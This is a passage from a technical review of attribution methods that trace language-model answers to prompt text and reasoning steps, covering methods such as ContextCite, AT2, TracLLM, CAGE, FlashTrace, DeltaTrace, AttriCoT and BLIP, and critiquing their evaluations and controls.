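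In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested only the ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts in the LongBench benchmark and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy, in per cent, by the share of tokens removed.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
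| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient times input | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

With half the tokens removed, the gradient norm was about two points behind ABO, and the methods differed clearly only when 90% or more were removed. The gradient norm's ranking therefore seems much more useful than its hit ratio suggests, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

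The equal-score row is a poor control. Equal scores do not rank the tokens, so the ones removed were presumably chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they protected the question from removal. If they did not, the control lost about 90% of the question as well as 90% of the documents, and a method could easily beat it just by keeping the question. The control's accuracy of zero is worse than guessing on what they describe as a multiple-choice task, which suggests that the model could no longer make sense of the prompt. A better control would keep the question and remove random tokens from the documents.

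### Whether the irrelevant text has any influence

The hit ratio counts attribution on irrelevant text as an error because, according to Zhang and colleagues, that text has "zero causal influence" on the answer. They infer this from how they built the prompt rather than measuring it. The model doesn't need the text to answer, but the text could still make "Yin" more or less likely.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured this on a similar task. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and a question about that code. Liu kept the prompt length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text, which was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (other sentences about secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the river).

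At 32,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-1.5B, neutral numbers lowered the probability of the correct code by a median of 0.4%, while competing text lowered it to less than 1% of its original value. Most of this larger drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing. Neutral text also had little effect on three other small models at up to 4,000 tokens, but it cut the probability by about 43% on OLMo-2-1B at 2,048 tokens.

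These results support the premise for most of the models Liu tested, but they don't prove it for other models or for essays. They also measure only the combined effect of all the neutral text. One neutral sentence could raise the probability and another lower it, and both should then receive a score.

For some methods, the premise is the wrong standard. TokenSHAP and AT2 use versions of the prompt with random parts removed, sometimes including the password. Without the password, "Yin" is very unlikely, but the other text can still change its log-probability considerably, say from −12 to −9. A score that includes this effect is correct by the method's definition, but it gives little information about the full prompt.

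Liu also measured the share of attention that the key sentence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answer hardly got worse until this share fell to about 0.35, and then it got worse quickly. Irrelevant text can therefore take up a lot of attention without changing the answer, which may be one reason attention-based scores spread so widely.

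Hiding irrelevant text from attention can give a misleading measure of its influence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid such text while keeping every other token in its original position. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, which the paper presents as evidence that length alone does harm. But when Liu hid neutral text in the same way, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 percentage points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and it lost nothing when the same text was visible. The likely cause is the long gap in positions, which models don't encounter in training. A tester who hid the essays could easily mistake the effect of this gap for the effect of the text.

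### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Someone who wants to trace an answer to its source may not need token scores at all. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME to score whole sentences. They keep each sentence with probability ½, give all altered prompts equal weight, and convert the probability p of the original answer to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. They also add a term to the sum that LIME minimises:

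λ Σ |w(i)|

Here w(i) is the attribution score of sentence i, and λ sets the strength of the term that makes most scores exactly zero. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences from 32 altered prompts, which would be too few to determine the scores without that term. They can be enough with it if only a few sentences matter, which the researchers found was usually the case in news summaries and answers to questions.

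This approach is well suited to finding a hidden password. About half of the altered prompts contain the password sentence, and the model can answer only when that sentence is present. The chance that a given irrelevant sentence appears in exactly the same 32 prompts is about one in four billion.

ContextCite needs new altered prompts for every answer, but its successor, AT2, needs them only for training. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 altered prompts each, or about 64,000 model runs. Scoring a new prompt then took less than half the time of a single run. They trained AT2 on individual tokens, but it also worked well for sentences when they summed the attention on each sentence's tokens.

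AT2's training helps explain its low hit ratio. The training rewards scores whose sum over the tokens left after random removal rises and falls with the log-odds of the answer. At 10,000 tokens on Mistral-7B, the irrelevant tokens had 17 times as much total attribution as the relevant ones. But if half the tokens are removed at random, the irrelevant tokens' sum varies only about 1.4 times as much as the relevant tokens' sum, assuming equal scores within each group. Low scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens therefore affect AT2's training much less than they affect the hit ratio.

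The training may also distort the scores, because the researchers removed tokens by blocking attention to them, a technique that failed in Liu's retrieval test. But random removal leaves many short gaps rather than one long gap, and nobody has measured whether short gaps cause similar problems.

Both methods have also passed a practical test of ranking. Each question in HotpotQA requires two passages out of several. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest, the model's answers improved, and by more than with ContextCite's ranking from 32 altered prompts. Removing whole passages, unlike pruning tokens, leaves the model with readable text.

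### Ranking passages in longer documents

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested rankings on stories, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia paragraphs that averaged between 10,614 and 18,409 words. They inserted five copies of a text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a chosen wrong answer, cut each document into passages of 100 words, and checked whether the top-ranked passages contained the inserted text. These are the results for the Wikipedia paragraphs:

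| Method | Share of top-ranked passages with inserted text | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |

The gradient method, which adds up the sizes of the token gradients in each passage, was no better than chance. Each of the five copies overlapped one or two of about 112 passages, so a random choice would be right 4–9% of the time. This result is evidence about how the method ranks passages, not how much attribution mass it gives them. It also casts doubt on the gradient norm's good results in the pruning test, which may have come partly from keeping the question.

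Leave-one-out did badly because there were five copies of the inserted text, so removing one left four others that had the same effect, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the two-word review. The best simple method gave the model one passage at a time and measured the probability of the answer. It worked because any single copy was enough, but it would fail if the answer required two passages, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie".

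TracLLM is meant to handle both cases. It scores groups of passages, keeps the best groups, splits them in half and repeats this until only single passages remain. It runs this search with several attribution methods and gives each passage its highest score from any of them. On all three kinds of document, it was at most 0.01 better than testing each passage alone, and on the Wikipedia paragraphs it took almost 100 times as long. These documents therefore don't show whether its more elaborate search is worth the extra time.

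Made-up passwords and planted answers have an advantage over real documents because the model cannot have learned them in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared models before and after training on some of the facts in the prompt. For ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods, they measured how similar each method's rankings were for the two models, on a scale where 1 means identical. On Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.36 to 0.43. If each prompt had six passages, as in the dataset they built, unrelated rankings would score about 0.3.

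Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer should score high whether or not the model already knows its content. But a model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage, and then a faithful score should fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want ContextCite to work this way and leave an answer unattributed if the model took it from memory. The two groups disagree about whether a score should measure a passage's influence on the answer or its support for the answer. A low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it states something the model already knew, so users who delete low-scoring passages may lose the evidence they need to check the answer.

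## Long answers and reasoning written by the model itself

The answer in the password test was a single token, "Yin". Current models often write thousands of tokens before they give an answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution method must then divide credit for the final answer between the user's prompt and the model's own earlier tokens, which receive much of it.

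*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Qwen3-8B and a retrieval question. As the model's reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens by attribution, compared with fewer than 10% when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

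### The attribution contract

Nguyen's demand that researchers specify the target, the tokens that can receive credit and what stays fixed is part of a proposal called the attribution contract. The contract splits the target into the number being explained and the output it belongs to, and adds the process that generated the output. For ordinary language models, Nguyen distinguishes three contracts, the first two of which gave the different scores for "noir" in the translation example:

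| Contract | Output explained | Tokens that can receive credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and earlier response | Nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt | Earlier response |
| Span-level | A stretch of the response | Prompt | The response |

In the experiment with OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 questions, the local contract gave 29% of the attribution to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and the rest to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered. For example, a developer might find an invented fact in a summary and see it attributed to the preceding words of the summary. The error may still originate with the source document, because the model could have written those words after misreading it.

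Prompt-token rankings under the prompt-conditioned and local contracts had a correlation of only 0.63. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so this result provides little evidence about long reasoning.

Choices inside the model may also need to stay fixed. OLMoE sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and the selection can change abruptly along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. With 200 points on the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in the logit was 47%. Nguyen reduced it to 17% by keeping the original selection of experts throughout. Even with the larger gap, the rankings still had some use, since they beat random ones on 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test.

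Holding the earlier response fixed prevents the model's own words from receiving credit, but it doesn't reassign that credit to the prompt, so a prompt word that shaped the answer only through the reasoning still receives none.

### Passing credit back

Suppose an answer draws 0.1 of its credit directly from prompt word A and 0.9 from a reasoning step. The step in turn draws 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B. Direct attribution gives A 0.1 and B 0, as if B were irrelevant. Passing the step's credit back gives

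A: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73

B: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

This calculation assumes that the part of a step the answer uses depends on the prompt in the same proportions as the whole step does, which can be wrong. If a step reads "Ann has 3 cats and Ben has 5 dogs" and the question is only about cats, the answer depends on the first half, but passing credit back still gives some to the prompt sentence about Ben's dogs. Smaller units reduce the problem but take more computation to score.

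### CAGE builds the whole graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply this calculation to complete responses. Their method, CAGE, can use any attribution method that scores one output at a time. It has four steps:

1. Score every generated sentence against everything before it, both prompt and response.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
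3. Divide each sentence's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the credit along every path from the chosen output back to the prompt.

If W is the table of normalised scores, with one row for each sentence being explained, then the total credit is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where W covers direct influence, W² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can draw on a later one.

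The second and third steps discard information. A prompt sentence that made a reasoning step less likely gets no credit or blame for it. Normalising also hides how strongly a reasoning step depended on earlier text. If removing two prompt sentences lowers a step's log-probability by 0.02 and 0.01, they get shares of two thirds and one third, just as they would if the falls were 20 and 10. A stock phrase such as "Let me work through this" can therefore pass on as much credit as a calculation. But Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE became substantially less faithful when they relaxed either of these two steps.

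One evaluation compared CAGE with direct attribution, which adds up the scores on the prompt and ignores those on the response. The deletion test replaced the highest-ranked prompt sentences one after another and measured the probability of the original output after each replacement. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match the drops in probability. Lower values are better for both metrics.

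CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, and a task that asks the model to repeat facts from a list. The comparisons covered two models, five underlying methods and both measures, and the average improvement was 11%. CAGE also scored better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic word problems, by 16% on average. The comparisons overlap, since both measures use the same curves and all the methods explained the same kinds of examples. Some gaps were tiny. With one underlying method, CAGE lowered RISE for Qwen3-8B on the list of facts from 0.185 to 0.184, while with simple sentence removal on MoreHopQA, RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230.

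The abstract's larger figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different measure on the word problems. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences and counted how many of the relevant ones received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. The deletion results are better evidence, because a method can score well on this measure by spreading credit evenly. In the published example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect result.

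### FlashTrace and the cost of long responses

CAGE works with sentences partly because scoring every generated token is slow. If the response has M tokens and the full text has N, a method that explains one token at a time has to score N tokens M times. HETA has the same problem, since Pramanik and colleagues handle a longer target by adding up HETA's scores for each target token, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the target's length.

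FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, explains a whole stretch of text at once. In an attention head, the contribution of source token j to position i is a(i, j) · v(j), where a is the attention weight and v is a vector that depends only on the source. The total contribution to a stretch S is therefore

Z(j) = Σ a(i, j) v(j) = v(j) · Σ a(i, j)

with both sums running over the positions i in S. FlashTrace first adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then multiplies the long vector once. If the vectors have D numbers, the work falls from about M × N × D to N × (M + D). For M = 5,000 and D = 4,096, that is about 2,250 times less arithmetic.

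The measured speedup was smaller but still large. For a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competitor, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. IFR also follows contributions through the layers, but for one target token at a time. The advantage mostly disappears when the answer is short. On questions with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, IFR took 5.1, and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, took 1.2.

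FlashTrace then scores each contribution by how much closer it brings the output vector:

score(j) = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z(j)‖)

Y is the sum of the vectors at the target positions, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Adding the target vectors first is an approximation, because they can cancel. For example, if each vector is a single number, two positions have values of 3 and −3, and a source contributes 1 to each, the separate scores are 1 and 0. The target values add up to 0, so the combined score is 0 and the source's influence is lost. On MoreHopQA, the version without this shortcut had a RISE of 0.116, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7.

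FlashTrace passes credit back by explaining the answer first, then the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they received. In the example with A and B, one such hop gives 0.73 and 0.27, as before. With longer chains, one hop leaves some credit on the reasoning tokens. If 90% of the credit goes to reasoning each time, the prompt has received only 19% after one hop, whereas CAGE continues until all the credit has reached the prompt.

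Pan and colleagues say that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but their own figures for MoreHopQA don't support this:

| Hops through the reasoning | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

IFR scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the same task, so FlashTrace was better even without passing credit back. Across 11 retrieval and reasoning tasks, FlashTrace had a lower RISE than IFR on nine and tied on one, but IFR had a lower MAS on six.

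The test may favour FlashTrace because the test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while the competing methods explained only the answer. This matters most for the largest reported gain, on generated code, where FlashTrace explained all the code and IFR explained only its last line. RISE was 0.013 for FlashTrace and 0.71 for IFR.

A later comparison also changes the picture for evidence recovery. The task hides chains of variable assignments, such as one variable set equal to another, in irrelevant text. The table shows what percentage of the relevant tokens each method ranked in its top tenth, first as Pan and colleagues reported it and then as *DeltaTrace* did:

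| Task and source of the figures | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step chains, Pan and colleagues | 13.6 | 21.2 | 69.8 |
| Two-step chains, *DeltaTrace* | 81.2 | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Four-step chain, Pan and colleagues | 25.3 | 22.9 | 75.5 |
| Four-step chain, *DeltaTrace* | 70.1 | 70.5 | 68.3 |

FlashTrace fell from a clear first in Pan and colleagues' comparison to last of the three in the later one, probably because the two comparisons ranked different tokens. Pan and colleagues ranked all input tokens, while the later comparison ranked only those in the passage, so high scores for the question or formatting no longer pushed the evidence out of the top tenth. The later comparison also used three hops for FlashTrace instead of one.

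### Explaining the reasoning and the answer together

DeltaTrace avoids the problem of passing credit back by targeting the total log-probability of the response, including the reasoning. This target is Nguyen's span-level contract.

The method runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words being explained. The response is the same in both runs. It then works backwards like an ordinary gradient calculation, but replaces the slope of each operation with the slope between the two runs:

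(output in real run − output in masked run) / (input in real run − input in masked run)

DeltaTrace assigns the full 0.49995 fall in probability to the word responsible for the 10-point lead, where the ordinary slope was almost flat. When two inputs of a product both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. On the formula for "not good film", this gives +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not", the same as Shapley values. DeltaTrace is complete, like integrated gradients, but how it divides the total depends on such splitting rules.

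On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. On competition mathematics, its RISE was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace had the lower RISE on the three tasks that require several separate facts. The test favors DeltaTrace because both put end-of-sequence tokens in the prompt and rescore the same full response. DeltaTrace's scores do not show which prompt words mattered for the answer alone, since a word that only affected the style of the reasoning can also score high.

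### Scoring larger units and removing steps

Scoring fewer, larger pieces of text also saves computation. MExGen, which adapts LIME and Shapley values to generated text, first scores large units such as sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. A decisive word in a low-scoring sentence therefore never gets its own score. MExGen attributes a response only to parts of the prompt, so it does not show how one reasoning step affected another.

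Step-to-step scores are the aim of AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested on four open reasoning models. They divide the question, reasoning and answer into units, remove one unit at a time and run the model on what is left. For every later unit, they record the average log-probability of its tokens. A linear formula then gives each pair of units a score:

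log-probability of unit t ≈ constant + Σ w(s, t) · z(s)

As in LIME, z(s) marks whether unit s is present. The sum runs over the units before t. Scoring all pairs for a question of 10 sentences and a response of 40 steps takes 50 altered runs.

The default version of this method, which Wei and colleagues describe as a structural causal model, amounts to occlusion. With one unit missing at a time and no penalty on the weights, the formula fits the data exactly when w(s, t) is the fall in log-probability from removing s. Like occlusion, it can therefore miss a unit's influence when another unit carries the same information. This is a serious problem here because reasoning models often repeat and check their own work. A second version also removes pairs of units, which could help, but it raised the test scores by only about 1% or less.

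The test removed up to 20% of the highest-ranked earlier units and measured the fall in log-probability. AttriCoT did better than its closest competitor, a masking method called Thought Anchors, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was 3–19% on school mathematics problems and at most 4% on logic puzzles. Part of this lead is expected because AttriCoT ranks units by the quantity the test measures, while Thought Anchors ranks them by the change in the whole next-token distribution. Asking a language model to rank the steps worked much worse than either method.

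The scores also suggest that reasoning steps depended strongly on the question at the start, less after that, and more again somewhere between halfway and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models return to the question to verify an answer, but they have not yet tested this.

Other researchers sum token scores over each reasoning step instead of removing steps. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues) combines attention with gradients and reports that early layers concentrate too much on the current step. Models trained on complete reasoning traces also learn to imitate the uninformative parts, so *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* sums integrated gradients over segments to find those that contribute to the answer.

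### Keeping the text or letting the model write on

AttriCoT removes a step and leaves everything after it unchanged. This can give a very different result from removing the step and letting the model continue from there. Consider a problem about 3 boxes of 4 apples and 5 loose ones, with this reasoning:

1. 3 × 4 = 12.
2. 12 + 5 = 17.
3. The answer is 17.

Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", and then gives the answer 17. If a tester removes the first step and keeps the second, the first step gets a score near zero for the answer, because the model can still read 17 from the second step. The first step may get a high score for the second step, because the model is less likely to write "12 + 5" before it has worked out 3 × 4. But if the model rewrote everything after the removed step, it would probably calculate 3 × 4 again and still arrive at 17.

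In symbols, if a is the answer, x the prompt and i the removed step, the fixed-text test measures

p(a | x, all steps except i)

Writing on from the gap measures

Σ p(c | x, steps before i) · p(a | x, steps before i, c)

where c runs over every continuation the model might write. The first formula concerns one particular text. The second includes the model's ability to repair the gap, take another route or go wrong. For a user who wants to know what a given response relied on, the first is the right question. For someone who wants to know whether a step was necessary to reach the answer, it is the second.

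The second takes much more computation, since testers cannot list all continuations and have to sample them. With 100 samples from each of two versions and about half of the answers correct, the difference between the two versions' accuracies has a standard error of 7 percentage points. That noise would hide small effects of single steps.

The same choice arises when the prompt changes. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. When the models wrote new responses, the suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 76.2% to 72.6%. Comparing these responses can't show where the suggestion took effect, because two sampled responses can differ in wording and structure for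 many other reasons. So Im and colleagues also held one response fixed, ran it with both prompts and compared next-token probabilities at each position.

To locate the effect inside the model, they trained a small module to edit the model's internal vectors so that its predictions under one prompt resembled those under the other. They then scored the edits with integrated gradients. Many of the highest scores fell on words of the question and on line breaks, indents and punctuation in the text. The effect of removing a single edit correlated with its score at 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. If a model carries information at such positions, a heat map of its reasoning may highlight blank space, and the words of a step may not show what information it passed to later steps.

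The deletion tests of CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and AttriCoT all use fixed responses, and the usual doubts about deletion apply to them. Their results show that the highlighted text made the recorded words more likely. A prompt sentence can do that without affecting the conclusion, for instance by supplying a name that the reasoning repeats. To find out whether the conclusion depends on a sentence, a tester would have to delete it, let the model write several new responses and count how often the final answer changes.

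## Evidence the model names and evidence confirmed by rerunning it

Many users of closed models can only send a prompt and read the answer. They can still look for influential text by asking the model which words mattered, or by searching for a small part of the input that gives the same answer on its own.

### Asking the model

A language model can list the words behind its answer with almost no extra computation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, proposes checking the list by removing those words and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need them.

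In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such lists on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. One record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. On ten datasets, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B for an answer and for a score for every field or every word. The prompts were a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

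The scores changed with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Scores for whole fields were often almost uncorrelated with the average scores of the words in them.

To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the resulting F1 curve. A smaller area indicates more faithful scores. They compared the models' own scores with those from two conventional methods, LEMON and CERTA. LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records into one of the pair until the answer flips, and scores a field by how often changing it was necessary for the flip.

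| | Models' own scores | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area after removing fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area after removing words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Suggested field changes that flipped the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

As in other deletion tests, methods that alter the input have an advantage here. CERTA flipped the answer every time, but it keeps changing values until that happens. The study also reports no random control, so it doesn't show whether the models' own scores were better than chance.

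Another problem is that F1 compares the answers with the correct labels, not with the model's original answers. Removing the words behind a wrong answer can correct that answer, which raises F1 and counts against a faithful explanation. This matters most for Llama on camera and watch listings, where its F1 started at only about 0.6.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run LIME itself. ChatGPT-5's replies usually described a full LIME calculation, including formulas, though several called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's replies named different methods for different records. The researchers conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure is a root cause of the unreliable scores. That may be right, but these replies are also self-explanations,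 so they are weak evidence of what the models did.

### Using the model's list as a shortlist

LEMON and CERTA need many model runs for each explanation. Ellmer, the hybrid method of Teofili and colleagues, reduces this number by testing only features that the model itself named:

1. Ask for scores with all three prompts.
2. Take the top k features from each reply, where k is half the fields or five words, and keep the k that appear most often.
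3. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, increase k.
4. Run a conventional method, but let it alter only the features on this shortlist.

With CERTA as the conventional method, Ellmer's faithfulness was within 0.01 of CERTA's on average. The reported saving is up to a factor of ten in the abstract but 10 to 100 times fewer tokens in the results section.

Ellmer's results suggest that the models' lists often include the features that matter, even when the ranking is poor. This is not very hard for fields, because most of the datasets have only three to eight and the shortlist starts with half of them. A random shortlist of the same size would be the obvious control. The result for words is more impressive, since the shortlist has only five words and records in some datasets average more than 190. Ellmer's weakness is that it never tests features left off the shortlist.

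### Searching for text that gives the same answer

Ellmer still produces attribution scores. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) instead look for a few sentences that reproduce the answer. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records. One record is 35 pages long, and there are more than 3,500 cases, so checking an answer against the whole document takes too long.

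If T is the full text, Q the question and L(T, Q) the model's answer, then a set of sentences P passes the test when

L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q)

Another language model decides whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. Testing every set of sentences is impossible for a long text. Even deleting one sentence at a time took more than two hours on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question.

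Their system, BLIP, is faster and works in two phases. First, it cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the original answer reappears, and switches to a binary search if that takes too long. Then it deletes sentences from what is left, starting at the end. After each successful deletion it doubles the number of sentences it tries to delete next, and after a failure it goes back to one. It stops when it can't delete anything more.

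Most of these runs are cheap because the first phase usually leaves only 10–20% of the text. Deleting from the end also lowers the cost, because the beginning of the prompt stays the same and model providers charge less for text they have just processed.

Lin and colleagues compared BLIP with two simpler approaches: asking a model to list the relevant sentences, and taking the 10% of the text most similar to the question. The table shows how often the text selected by each simpler approach reproduced the answer, followed by BLIP's results with GPT-4o-mini.

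| Texts | Sentences listed by GPT-4o | Most similar 10% | Share of text BLIP kept | BLIP's cost relative to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 65% | 78% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 77% | 69% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 79% | 55% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| Contracts | 71% | 62% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Medical research | 76% | 49% | 11.3% | 1.2 |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2 Flash did worse than GPT-4o on average, ranging from 37% to 71%. All three models are old, and newer ones may list better evidence. A failure doesn't prove that the listed sentences were irrelevant. In one example, people understood that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon, but the model needed an earlier sentence with the company's name.

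BLIP's accuracy was 100% by design, because it returns only text that has passed the test. This guarantee depends on equivalence being judged correctly. In a separate test on 2,000 pairs of sentences, the models used as judges were right about 94% of the time.

The better evidence for BLIP comes from questions about two large tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96–100% of the questions, compared with 58–83% for models asked to list them. In a small study, eight people rated BLIP's evidence 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and evidence from similarity search 3.1.

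### What "minimal" guarantees

BLIP's result is minimal in the sense that removing any one sentence changes the answer, but a smaller subset may still preserve it. Lin and colleagues describe a four-sentence text for which the model gives the original answer only from sentence 1 by itself, sentences 1–3, or the full text. BLIP removes sentence 4 and then stops, because no pair of the remaining sentences gives the original answer, so it returns three sentences when sentence 1 would be enough.

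They argue that this can't happen if every set that works can grow back into the full text one sentence at a time without changing the answer. But this condition is too weak. Suppose that sentences 1 and 4 also give the original answer, and so do sentences 1, 2 and 4. Sentence 1 can then grow back by adding 4, 2 and 3 in that order, but a search that starts from the full text and tries to remove sentence 4 first will still get stuck at sentences 1–3.

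A stricter condition is enough, namely that adding sentences to a set that works never changes the answer. If sentence 1 works alone, then sentences 1 and 2 must work together, so the search can't get stuck at three sentences. This condition holds often but not always. When Lin and colleagues added random sentences to the sets they found, the answer stayed the same in 81–98% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

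Even then, an entirely different set of sentences elsewhere in the text could be shorter.

### Questions reduced to nonsense

Earlier research had shown that a model can give the same answer even when its input is reduced to text that means nothing to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from a question, reran the model, and repeated this for as long as the answer stayed the same. They called this input reduction. They estimated importance with gradient times input and left the passage containing the answer intact.

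One passage describes how Nikola Tesla spent money from an investor, Astor, on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another passage describes where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The first word removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The question could then have been about either team, but the model kept answering correctly with a confidence of about 0.9 until only a few words were left.

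Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Models learn from complete questions and never learn to be unsure about fragments. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(x̃)

The first sum rewards correct answers y on normal inputs x. In the second, H(x̃) is the entropy of the model's output on a reduced input x̃. This entropy is highest when the model gives every answer equal probability. λ sets the weight of the second sum.

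| Task | Average words left, before fine-tuning | Average words left, after | Human accuracy on full inputs | Human accuracy on reduced inputs, before | Human accuracy on reduced inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.27 | 4.97 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 2.87 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 1.50 | 2.20 | 55.4–76.4 | 27.7–60.6 | 32.4–63.9 |

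After fine-tuning, the question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have the same effect.

In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. Questions about a passage shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 and 2.7 on average. BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

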